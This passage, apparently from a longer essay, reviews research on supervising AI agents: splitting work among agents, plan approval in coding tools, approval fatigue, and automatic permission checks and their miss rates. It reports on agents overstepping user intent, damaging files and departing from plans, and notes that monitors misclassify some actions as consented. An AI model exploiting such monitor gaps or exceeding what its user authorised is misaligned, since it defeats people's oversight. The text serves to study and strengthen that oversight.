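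Splitting context can lead agents to make conflicting decisions. Suppose the shop has one agent for payments and another for deliveries, and the customer who paid $48 twice also received a damaged parcel. The payments agent refunds the duplicate charge. The delivery agent, which read the account just before that refund, refunds everything she paid, or $96. Each decision is reasonable given what the agent had read, but the shop has returned $144 to a customer who paid $96. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its design was poorly suited to tasks where all agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, such as most coding.

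Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but have difficulty when they are peers with no clear hierarchy. Pipelines with fixed roles are closer to the first case.

Software can also enforce a handover. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of users who shared something, such as a budget or a food order. Groups did worse in all four settings when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Blocking agents from placing a group order until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running them again. Those agents represented different users, so the experiment is weak evidence about specialised roles, but the shop could use the same remedy by blocking any refund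 until the agent has read what the other agents have done on the account.

### Single agents compared with teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models on six sets of tasks, as single agents and in four kinds of team, and gave each arrangement the same tools and overall computing budget. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's success rate.

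| Tasks | Single agent | Team with a lead agent | Best of the four kinds of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −39.1% |

The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%. Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, so they may become less useful for tasks of this size as models improve.

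The examples that Kim and colleagues give from the two extremes are more relevant to the four stages than the averages are. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team divided the work almost by stage, with one agent handling the recipe, another the inventory and another the crafting. The separate agents added messages but no useful information, since looking up a recipe takes a moment and every agent could see the inventory. In financial analysis, the team divided the work by topic: one agent covered regulation and news, another covered company filings and another covered the effects on operations. Each agent acquired and interpreted its own information. The tasks differ too, so these examples are not a test of the two ways of dividing work, but they suggest that engineers who want the best performance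 will often divide by topic, which doesn't keep the stages apart.

Anthropic's test seems to contradict the result for web research. Its team of a Claude Opus 4 lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2%. But Anthropic's teams typically use almost four times as many tokens as its single agents, and Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on a test of web browsing. So much of the gain probably came from doing more work, not from having separate roles. That is still a good reason to use a team when a job is too big for one context window.

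Kim and colleagues report that agents working independently amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a team with a lead. These figures estimate the extra work that poor coordination causes, rather than the increase in failures. Independent agents succeeded on 37.0% of tasks on average and single agents on 46.6%, so independent agents failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents.

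### Could a person take over one of the roles?

A boundary between stages let a designer assign the work on one side to a person. For an agent's role, this means a person could receive the same inputs as the agent, do the job in the time available, and produce something the next agent has to use.

The factory's operators come close to being replaceable by a person, since someone has already done their job through the same interface. Anthropic's subagents are harder to replace. The lead agent creates them as needed, usually three to five at a time, and in the 2025 design it waited for all of them to finish, so an employee who took over one search would hold up the others. The employee's answer would not be binding either, because the lead agent could send another subagent to investigate the same question.

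Inspection is easier than replacement. *InconLens* (2026) points out that a coordinating agent's messages give a compact record of a team's progress and changes of strategy. A manager could read these messages far more quickly than the full history of every subagent, but she would not learn from them what the subagents had read and left out.

She would also have to look at the work as a whole. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) suggests having people check each role's instructions, the handovers and the criteria for finishing, but warns that checking each component cannot replace checking the system. If one clerk reviewed the shop's payments agent and another reviewed its delivery agent, each could approve a sensible refund and the shop would still pay out $144.

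For the double charge, the shop could use two agents to build a boundary that passes the test. The first has only lookup tools and fills in a short form about the charges. The second sees only the form and chooses a remedy, which ordinary software carries out. A clerk could take over the second agent's job on any day. Every handover loses information, so the shop has little reason to divide the work further, and it needs a separate role only where it may want to put a person.

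## What does a person control by approving an agent's plan?

The shop's two-agent design for refunds gives a clerk one well-defined job that she can take over. Coding agents instead usually involve a person after they have investigated and written a plan. The person accepts, edits or rejects the plan before the agent acts. Plan approval therefore puts a person between the planner and the executor.

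A developer at the shop might use such an agent to prevent double charges in the first place. She asks it to fix the checkout program, and after reading the code it proposes three steps:

1. Disable the "Pay" button after the first click.
2. Before charging a card, check for a duplicate payment and reject it.
3. Add tests for both changes and run them.

The plan is short and sensible, and she would probably approve it, but it doesn't define a duplicate payment. The agent could follow the plan by comparing order numbers, or by rejecting any second payment of the same amount from the same card within ten minutes. The second rule would turn away a customer who bought a $48 lamp and came back for another.

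### Plan modes in current coding agents

Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot all have a plan mode. In the usual sequence, described in Cursor's *Plan Mode*, the agent asks clarifying questions, searches the code and writes a plan, which the developer can edit before clicking to build it. Smith explains in *Introducing Plan Mode* that the plan is a text file with file paths and code references, and that the developer can add or remove tasks. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* recommends Codex's plan mode for tasks that are complex, ambiguous or hard to describe.

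Copilot's version in the code editor VS Code has the most elaborate review. According to Microsoft's *Plan work with agents in VS Code*, the developer can rewrite the plan, comment on particular lines and send it back for revision, but she can't approve it while she has unsent comments. Microsoft advises her to check whether the plan solves the right problem, fits the existing code, states its assumptions and includes adequate tests.

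An agent can act while it is still planning. Claude Code, for example, reads files and runs commands to explore the project. By default, auto mode's automatic check reviews those commands. If auto mode is unavailable, Claude Code asks the developer before running any command outside a built-in list of read-only ones. Claude Code blocks edits until she approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where she has enabled the option to bypass permissions. In those sessions, only its instructions keep the model from changing the code.

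A developer can also ask an ordinary agent to write a plan and wait for approval. Microsoft notes that this request guides the agent's behaviour but doesn't change its permissions. The shop had the same choice with its refund agent. It could remove the refund tool, or leave the tool in place and tell the agent to report facts.

### What approval permits

In Claude Code, approving a plan also changes the agent's permissions. The developer can approve it and switch to auto mode, approve it and review each edit, or tell Claude to keep planning. (One key, Shift+Tab, leaves plan mode at most times but approves the plan if the approval prompt is open.)

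Microsoft warns that "approving a plan and approving tool actions are separate decisions". In VS Code, a developer can approve a Copilot plan without starting work on it, for example to switch to a cheaper model first.

In the command-line version of Copilot, GitHub suggests choosing "Accept plan and build on autopilot" and then granting all permissions. If a developer grants only limited permissions, Copilot automatically denies any action that would need her approval, so it may not finish the task.

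Codex has separate settings for when it must ask permission and which files it can reach. Under OpenAI's Auto preset, it asks before editing files outside the working folder or running a command that needs the network.

| Choice | What the agent can then do without asking |
|---|---|
| Claude Code: approve and use auto mode | Edit most files in the project, and take other actions that pass an automatic check |
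| Claude Code: approve and review edits | Read files, but not edit them |
| Copilot in VS Code: implement the plan | Whatever the session's permissions allow |
| Copilot command line: autopilot with all permissions | Use any tool, including to delete files |
| Codex: implement under the Auto preset | Edit files and run commands in the working folder |

These permissions don't depend on the plan's content. The checkout plan doesn't mention the shop's refund program, but an agent in auto mode can still edit that program if it is in the same project as the checkout program.

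### If the agent departs from the plan

Claude Code's automatic check doesn't cover most edits inside the project. When it does review an action, it looks for signs of danger, such as a command that goes beyond the user's request, reaches an unfamiliar system or seems to come from hostile text. An unplanned change to the refund program might not trigger it.

The developer can set limits in conversation. If she tells Claude to wait for her review before deploying the new checkout, the check blocks deployment until she lifts the restriction, even if Claude judges that the review has happened. But the check finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so the restriction can be lost if the software replaces that part of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic recommends a permission rule for a firm guarantee. A rule is also safer if the restriction appears only in the plan, because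 the documented protection covers limits that the user states.

Approvals in conversation are narrower. If the check blocks a dangerous command, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch of code it would overwrite, to approve it. A vague line in an approved plan, such as "publish the changes", would probably not be enough.

If the agent builds the wrong thing, Cursor recommends undoing the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again, which it says is often faster than correcting the agent through follow-up messages. This works well for code because programmers routinely keep earlier versions, but it would not bring back money that a refund agent had sent.

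*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental agent that can consult the developer when it departs from its plan. In an initial survey of 21 engineers, 11 preferred an agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only about something risky or unexpected. But the agent has to notice the departure itself. An agent that matched payments by card and amount would not report a departure, because it would be following step 2 as it understood it.

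The plan in an ordinary coding agent is only text that the model reads, and separate settings limit the model's tools. Security researchers, by contrast, use programs to enforce plans.

### An experiment with planning and execution

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people get better results by taking part in planning, in execution or in both. The researchers asked 248 people to complete six everyday tasks with an assistant in a simulated environment. Some could add, delete, rewrite or split the steps of the assistant's plan, while others had to use the plan as written. During execution, some reviewed each action and could approve it, comment on it or specify a different one, while for others the assistant carried out the whole plan automatically. Combining these conditions gave four groups of 60 to 64 people.

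The researchers rated plans from 1 to 5. They had chosen three tasks where the assistant's original plan was flawed and three where it was good. The last four columns give the percentage of people in each group who got a correct result.

| Task | Original plan's rating | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | 2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
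| Pay a credit card debt | 3 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | 5 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book two flights | 5 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing made all three good plans worse on average. The effect was clearest for the alarms, where editing also significantly reduced the share of correct results. People deleted steps 394 times and added steps 183 times, so some people may have removed details that the assistant needed.

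Editing the plan did help with the currency exchange. The original plan put both exchanges in one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. People who supervised only the execution could not fix this because they could not add a step. Those who could edit the plan only had to split the step in two, but few succeeded. The error is partly an artefact of the software, since current agents can take many actions per step.

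The trip to Japan had the opposite problem. The plan was good, but one step was to select an itinerary from several suggestions, and the assistant usually picked one that didn't match the request. Nobody could have found that error by reading the plan. Supervising execution raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, but most people still got a wrong result. This was the only significant improvement from involvement in execution on any task.

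Across all groups, people finished with a top-rated plan 717 times, and about a third of these plans still produced a wrong result. Nearly half of those failures involved a wrong detail in an action. In almost all the other failures, the assistant failed to produce a valid action.

The assistant used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old when the study appeared. A current model would make far fewer mistakes of both kinds, so the success rates are a poor guide to how well current products perform. If the plans were better, people would have fewer errors to fix but just as many chances to spoil something that works.

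### Did involvement improve people's judgement?

He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted each plan and each result. They counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a good one or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups scored about 50% for plans and 65% for results, so neither kind of involvement improved calibration overall. Three of the six plans were flawed, so a person could score 50% by trusting every plan.

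The score for plans has a weakness. People judged whether a plan would lead to a correct outcome, but the researchers checked their answers against the plan's rating. The credit card plan was rated 3, yet it led to a correct result for 78% of the people who let the assistant do everything. The researchers counted the 79% of that group who trusted the plan as wrong. They counted people who trusted the Japan plan as right, although that plan almost always failed.

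The score for results compares people's trust with what happened, so it doesn't have this problem, but it shows no benefit either. For the trip to Japan, the share of people who judged the result correctly ranged from 28% to 42% across the groups. Supervising the execution gave some people the chance to correct an itinerary, but it didn't make the groups noticeably better at recognising a wrong one.

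People who edited plans also reported more mental demand and frustration, and were less confident in the plans. Their lower confidence would have been useful if it had applied mainly to the flawed plans, but there was no sign of this in the calibration scores.

Participants in the experiment could not return to the plan once execution had started. One participant said a better process would be "plan, test, observe, back to planning". Current coding agents allow this, so a developer who discovers the problem with the second lamp can change the plan and try again.

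### Treating the plan as a record of the work

The people in that experiment were online recruits with unfamiliar software. Professional developers know more about their agents' weaknesses, but some of them rely on plans even more heavily. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All but one used agents several times a week, and 12 worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers described four forms of oversight:

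- Control in advance: setting permissions and writing standing instructions, such as a list of things the agent must never delete.
- Co-planning: drafting a plan with the agent and dividing the work into small tasks.
- Real-time monitoring: watching the agent work and interrupting it if necessary.
- Review afterwards: reading the code, running tests and asking for corrections.

The categories partly reflect the interviewers' questions, which asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's work. The developers' comments about each form are more informative than the number of forms.

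They rarely watched agents in real time, perhaps because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly. Many preferred to put their effort into planning. One had learned to do so after an agent made an important technical choice in one part of a project, forgot it hours later and made a different choice in another part.

Developers also found it hard to know how much detail a plan needed. One gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent writes code for that exact route, while a good programmer would realise that the length of the stop should be adjustable. Similarly, the developer with the checkout plan knows what she means by a duplicate payment, but may not notice that she hasn't told the agent.

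After the agent had finished, several developers treated its plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One developer, who looked at the plan and commented on anything they didn't like, said, "I don't care what it does in between." Reading a plan is much quicker than reading someone else's code, especially since developers felt they had to reread all the code after each correction.

The agent writes the plan before doing the work, so the plan can't show what happened afterwards. Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from their plans. Even an agent that follows the checkout plan perfectly could use either definition of a duplicate payment, and the developer could not tell which from step 2.

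Some of the developers didn't take this shortcut for important work. One read and approved every line because colleagues would expect an explanation of how the code worked. Others relied on tests, which help if a person decides what they should check. One developer argued that people must take full responsibility for the tests. If the checkout agent wrote them itself, it might reuse the program's definition of a duplicate, and the tests would pass even if that definition were wrong.

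Interviews can show that developers have this habit, but not how often it leads to mistakes. Developers who give agents longer tasks may also behave differently. They would have more reason to check the result, because the agent does more work after the plan, but they would also have more to read.

### Why people reject so many plans

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks many people approve permission requests by reflex and examine plans more carefully. This is plausible because a plan describes the work in ordinary language at a natural pause, while a permission request may interrupt the developer with a technical command.

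The size of a plan could also explain much of the difference. Suppose people objected to each decision in a plan 3% of the time, the same rate at which they reject permission requests, and rejected the whole plan if they objected to any part of it. If the decisions were independent, people would reject about 39% of plans with 16 decisions (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Real decisions are not independent, and nobody has published how many a typical plan contains. But people could reject far more plans than permission requests without looking at each decision any more carefully.

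A rejected plan doesn't necessarily contain an error either. The only way to decline a plan at Claude Code's prompt is to keep planning and tell Claude what to change. A developer might do this because she wants more detail or has thought of a better idea. For example, reading about the "Pay" button might remind her that the shop's phone app has one too, so she changes her request, even though the plan was a reasonable response to the original one.

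The two kinds of prompt also come up in different situations. Makers recommend planning for large or unclear tasks, where a first proposal is more likely to be wrong, while Anthropic acknowledges that most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work because the agent hasn't built anything yet.

These explanations are compatible, and Anthropic's percentages can't distinguish between them. Researchers could learn more by classifying what people write when they reject a plan, or by putting known errors into plans and counting how many people find them. Anthropic reports an experiment like the second with dangerous commands, but not with plans. The closest evidence is from He and colleagues, whose participants mostly trusted the flawed plans.

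Plan approval is still useful when a person changes their mind. By adding the phone app, the developer gets the agent to do what she wants before it spends an hour on something else. The 39% figure is therefore good evidence that people use plans to steer agents, but much weaker evidence that they catch agents' mistakes.

### What to do and how to do it

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at who makes the decisions during a whole session. Anthropic used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attribute each decision to the user or to Claude.

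Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

The percentages include sessions without a formal plan, so they don't measure the effect of plan approval. They also give trivial and important decisions equal weight, and depend on a model's reading of the transcript. If Claude proposes an approach and a person accepts it with one click, it is debatable who made the decision. A choice that Claude makes without writing about it may not be counted.

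How the person and Claude divide decisions affects how much Claude does before the person speaks again. Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average. That number fell to about eight when people made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and rose to about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

Anthropic summarises the pattern as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it. In the four-stage model, most of what Anthropic calls execution decisions still belong to decision selection, because choosing what code to write is a choice among possible actions. Action implementation begins only when the software saves the file or runs the command. So people made most of the broad decisions, and Claude made most of the detailed ones.

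Details can matter more than the approach. The definition of a duplicate payment is a planning decision if the developer discusses it beforehand and an execution decision if the agent settles it while writing the code, but it affects the shop's customers the same way in both cases.

### What the developer has decided

If the developer approves the three-step plan and chooses auto mode, the decisions in the checkout job divide roughly as follows.

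| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether to fix the checkout | The developer |
| Which code to read first | The agent, before she sees the plan |
| What causes the double charges | The agent, though she can dispute it |
| Which fixes to make | The agent proposes them and she accepts |
| What counts as a duplicate payment | The agent, because the plan doesn't define it |
| Which files to edit and how | The agent |
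| What the tests should check | Mostly the agent |
| Whether to deploy the new program | The developer, if she has restricted deployment |

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the choices the plan spells out are at level 5, where the machine acts on its suggestion if a person approves. The choices it leaves open are at level 7 or higher, because the agent acts and she finds out later, if she reads the code. She can bring the edits back to level 5 by reviewing each one, but then she has to notice the faulty rule in the code, and she loses much of the time the agent saves her.

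Approval also comes later than Wickens's advice would suggest. By the time the developer sees the plan, the agent has diagnosed the problem and chosen a solution. She can reject that solution, but she probably doesn't see the alternatives the agent considered.

The clarifying questions in plan mode come earlier and can give her more control. If the agent asks whether to match payments by order number or by card and amount, it leaves the choice to her. But the agent decides what to ask. Microsoft's sample request instructs the agent to identify the decisions that the developer needs to make, but this helps only if the agent recognises them as decisions.

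She can also take a decision back from the agent by writing it into the plan. For example, she can change step 2 to reject a second payment "for the same order number". The agent may still get this wrong, but she can check by buying two lamps in separate orders and seeing whether both payments go through.

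## How well do people supervise agents that both decide and act?

If the developer approves the checkout plan and chooses auto mode, the agent makes most of the detailed choices and carries them out. Her remaining job is to notice when something goes wrong. Many companies depend on people doing this well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

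The lumberjack effect predicts that the developer will handle a failure worse than if she had chosen and made the changes herself. Experiments with agents have so far tested this only indirectly, but they have shown more clearly that people miss agents' errors, and for more than one reason.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described a similar job in process plants, where computers controlled production and operators watched them. A designer who considers people unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the rest to the operator, who has to monitor the computer and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both tasks harder.

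Taking over requires skill, which operators lose if they only watch. It also requires knowledge of the plant's current state. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to learn what the process was doing. In an emergency, an operator has to act without that preparation.

Research on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour when watching a display on which little happens. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is unclear how the operator can judge whether those decisions are right.

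Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned through manual control, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to agents and summarises it as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than a person can follow, so she starts approving requests without paying close attention (approval fatigue). Over a longer period, delegating the work also erodes the knowledge she needs to judge it.

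Mitchell and colleagues suggest that training could make this worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans. This is plausible, but they have not shown that it happens.

The position paper reports no new experiment, and some of its evidence, such as a study of brain activity during essay writing, is only distantly related to agents. Approval fatigue and skill loss also need separate evidence, because a person can on her first day approve something without reading it, while losing a skill takes time.

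### One dangerous command among many prompts

The largest experiment on approval comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's requests. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

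Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. The drop looks like fatigue, but unless the timing was random, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and their own projects weren't at risk. Developers may be more careful with their own work, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half. Anthropic was also testing its own product, which it was about to make the default for many users.

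The experiment is strong evidence that people pay little attention to repeated prompts. It does not test the lumberjack effect, because every tester worked with the same degree of automation and none had to take over the agent's work.

People also approve harmful actions for reasons other than fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not give enough information to judge the command. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

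According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on one line. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

### Approving less and interrupting more

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises Anthropic's 2026 study of how people use Claude Code. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among people with roughly 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

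Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary. This could support the objection, which Mitchell and colleagues consider, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way.

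The usage data don't record how many errors people missed, so they can't show how well people supervise agents. Someone who no longer receives approval prompts can correct the agent only by interrupting it, so some increase in interruptions is to be expected. People most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), but 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users are also the ones who chose to keep using the product, and they may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

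### Errors that look like success

In tests of return-to-manual performance, people know when to take over, but an agent's supervisor may have to notice on her own that a plausible result is wrong. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late, and recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A coding agent's failure is not obvious when its faulty program passes its tests.

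*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice such errors. In the study, 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and was wrong but passed the checks in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

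Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with available results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the final program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the agent wrote code to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

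Most people tried to check the code. In only six of the 43 failures, they did no checking beyond what the task required. In another 28, they ran general checks or looked for a different problem. In five, they produced output that exposed the error but did not recognise it, and in the last four they recognised the error but did not fix it. As in the space capsule experiment, looking at the right evidence was not always enough. Approval fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because people had only six tasks to complete.

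The seven people who rated themselves advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent errors, compared with 17% for the six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that people supervising a programming agent need to know programming, and that experience with agents is not enough.

A visible failure may make people more alert for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the effect fades.

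Everyone in the experiment used the same agent, so although it shows that people miss plausible errors, it doesn't show that automation was the cause. Programmers also miss errors in code they write themselves. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared how well people find errors in handwritten and chatbot-assisted code. Its 35 participants each wrote one short program by hand and produced another with a chatbot, without being told that they would later have to understand the code. They then searched both programs for errors the researchers had inserted. On average, they found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves and finished the search 20% faster.

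This supports the idea that doing the work helps a person find faults in it. But the participants knew there were errors to find, which removed the hardest part of a supervisor's job, and they used a chatbot rather than an agent.

### Learning, understanding and taking over

Two other experiments measured what people knew after AI had helped them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar software library. Half had access to a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the chatbot group scored 4.15 points lower on average. (Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, but it is about 15% of the available points.) The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors.

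Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the chatbot. Four people who had it write all the code averaged 39%, while seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. The groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more motivated learners may simply have asked better questions. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people using them spend less time working out what to ask.

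This experiment measured how well people learned a new skill, though it is often relevant to discussions of skill loss. Bainbridge's operators already had their skills and lost them through lack of practice. To show that people lose skills this way when they use agents, researchers would have to test experienced people before and after a long period of delegation.

The closest equivalent to a return-to-manual test is an experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), in which 54 computer science students built a web page for a game similar to tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their files. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so the students had to decide how to use them and write the program themselves. Both groups then answered questions about their own code and added new features to it, with only the limited chatbot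 to help.

The agent group completed the first task more accurately but understood their code much less well. They were also slightly more accurate on the second task. The researchers report that this advantage reversed once they controlled for accuracy on the first task, meaning that among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent tended to do worse at extending them.

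That adjustment is hard to interpret, because the agent itself affected how good the first program was. A student who produced an excellent program with the limited chatbot was probably a strong programmer, but a weaker student might have produced one with the agent. The study controlled for scores on a background quiz, but a short quiz can't capture every difference in ability. A cleaner test would give both groups the same correct program before asking them to extend it.

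### Does this amount to a lumberjack effect?

These experiments measured different things, and only some of them compared more automation with less.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | What it says about the lumberjack effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People and an automatic check | Nothing directly, since all the people had the same automation |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Correct code, silent errors and visible errors | People miss plausible errors, but perhaps not because of automation |
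| Shen and Tamkin | A chatbot and no AI | More help can leave people with less knowledge for diagnosing errors |
| Oertel and colleagues | Code written by hand and with a chatbot | More help makes errors somewhat harder to find |
| Balepur and colleagues | An agent and a limited chatbot | More help improves the first result and reduces understanding, but does not clearly worsen performance without the agent |

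The results on understanding fit Wickens's explanation of the effect. But the effect also requires worse performance after a failure, and Balepur and colleagues did not find that without their adjustment.

None of the five experiments can show which stage causes the effect, either. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the agent both chose the code and edited the files, so any harm could come from decision selection, action implementation or both.

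### Can software check the agent instead?

If people miss about six out of seven dangerous commands, perhaps something other than a person should check them. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans.

According to Anthropic, the check has two stages. A fast filter first flags tool calls that might be dangerous, deliberately erring on the side of flagging. Only flagged calls go to a slower second stage, which reasons about whether the user authorised the action. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. The rate of wrongly blocked actions matters because a check could catch every dangerous command simply by blocking everything.

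Anthropic's testers would have added little as a second line of defence. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of the 116 it allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

That calculation applies only to people who click through prompts without reviewing them carefully. In a smaller test, Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, it might treat a request to clean up some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. The developer who made that request would know what she meant, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

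Other automatic checks can be much worse. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested several on tasks in which one command would cause harm. Three blocked that command in only 2%, 9% and 15% of the tasks, and made false blocks about as often in harmless versions of the tasks. The check that stopped the harmful command in 9% of tasks blocked at least one command in 87% of them, so a check can interrupt people often and still give them little protection.

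Auto mode is a reasonable replacement for prompts that people barely read, but it does not replace the rest of the supervisor's job. An action can be authorised and harmless to the computer but still wrong. If the checkout agent writes the rule that turns away a customer buying a second lamp, there is no security reason to block it, so a person still has to notice the mistake.

The developer also gets the cases the check can't resolve. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to asking her for approval. She may not have looked at the work for an hour, and now has to judge an action the software has repeatedly blocked. Her situation is close to that of Bainbridge's operator, who needs time to understand the process but takes over when it is already in trouble.

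Software might help by drawing the developer's attention to specific choices the agent made. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether automatic monitors can find important decisions that an agent did not raise with its user, and provide evidence the user can check. For the checkout program, a useful monitor would flag that the agent had defined a duplicate payment as one with the same card and amount as another. The developer could judge that definition in seconds, but she might never find it by reading all the code.

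### Keeping people able to supervise

Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to preserve supervisors' attention and skill. Supervisors could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, take regular breaks, or periodically do the work without AI. A company could also plant known errors in the agent's output and give people who miss them retraining or rest.

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some support to the last idea. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent errors they resolved rose from 28% in those tasks to 51% in the next three. Practice could explain some of this improvement. If alertness does fade after one correct result, planted errors would have to be frequent, but Bainbridge advised against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate because the operator would stop trusting it. A company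 could tell people which errors it had planted as soon as they responded, so that they did not blame the agent for them.

Planted errors can reveal that a clerk has stopped noticing bad refunds, but she can't learn from them how to investigate a disputed charge if she has never done it herself. Doing the work without AI is expensive, but it gives her that practice.

### An experiment that would test the effect

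To test whether an agent produces the lumberjack effect, researchers would need to vary the stage at which a person steps in and then make the agent fail. The shop's billing complaints would suit this well. All participants would first need to know how to handle complaints by hand, ideally from already doing it as their job. Researchers would then randomly assign them to five groups.

| Group | What the agent does | What the clerk does |
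|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Handles the whole complaint |
| 2 | Finds the records | Diagnoses the problem, chooses a remedy and carries it out |
| 3 | Also diagnoses the problem | Chooses a remedy and carries it out |
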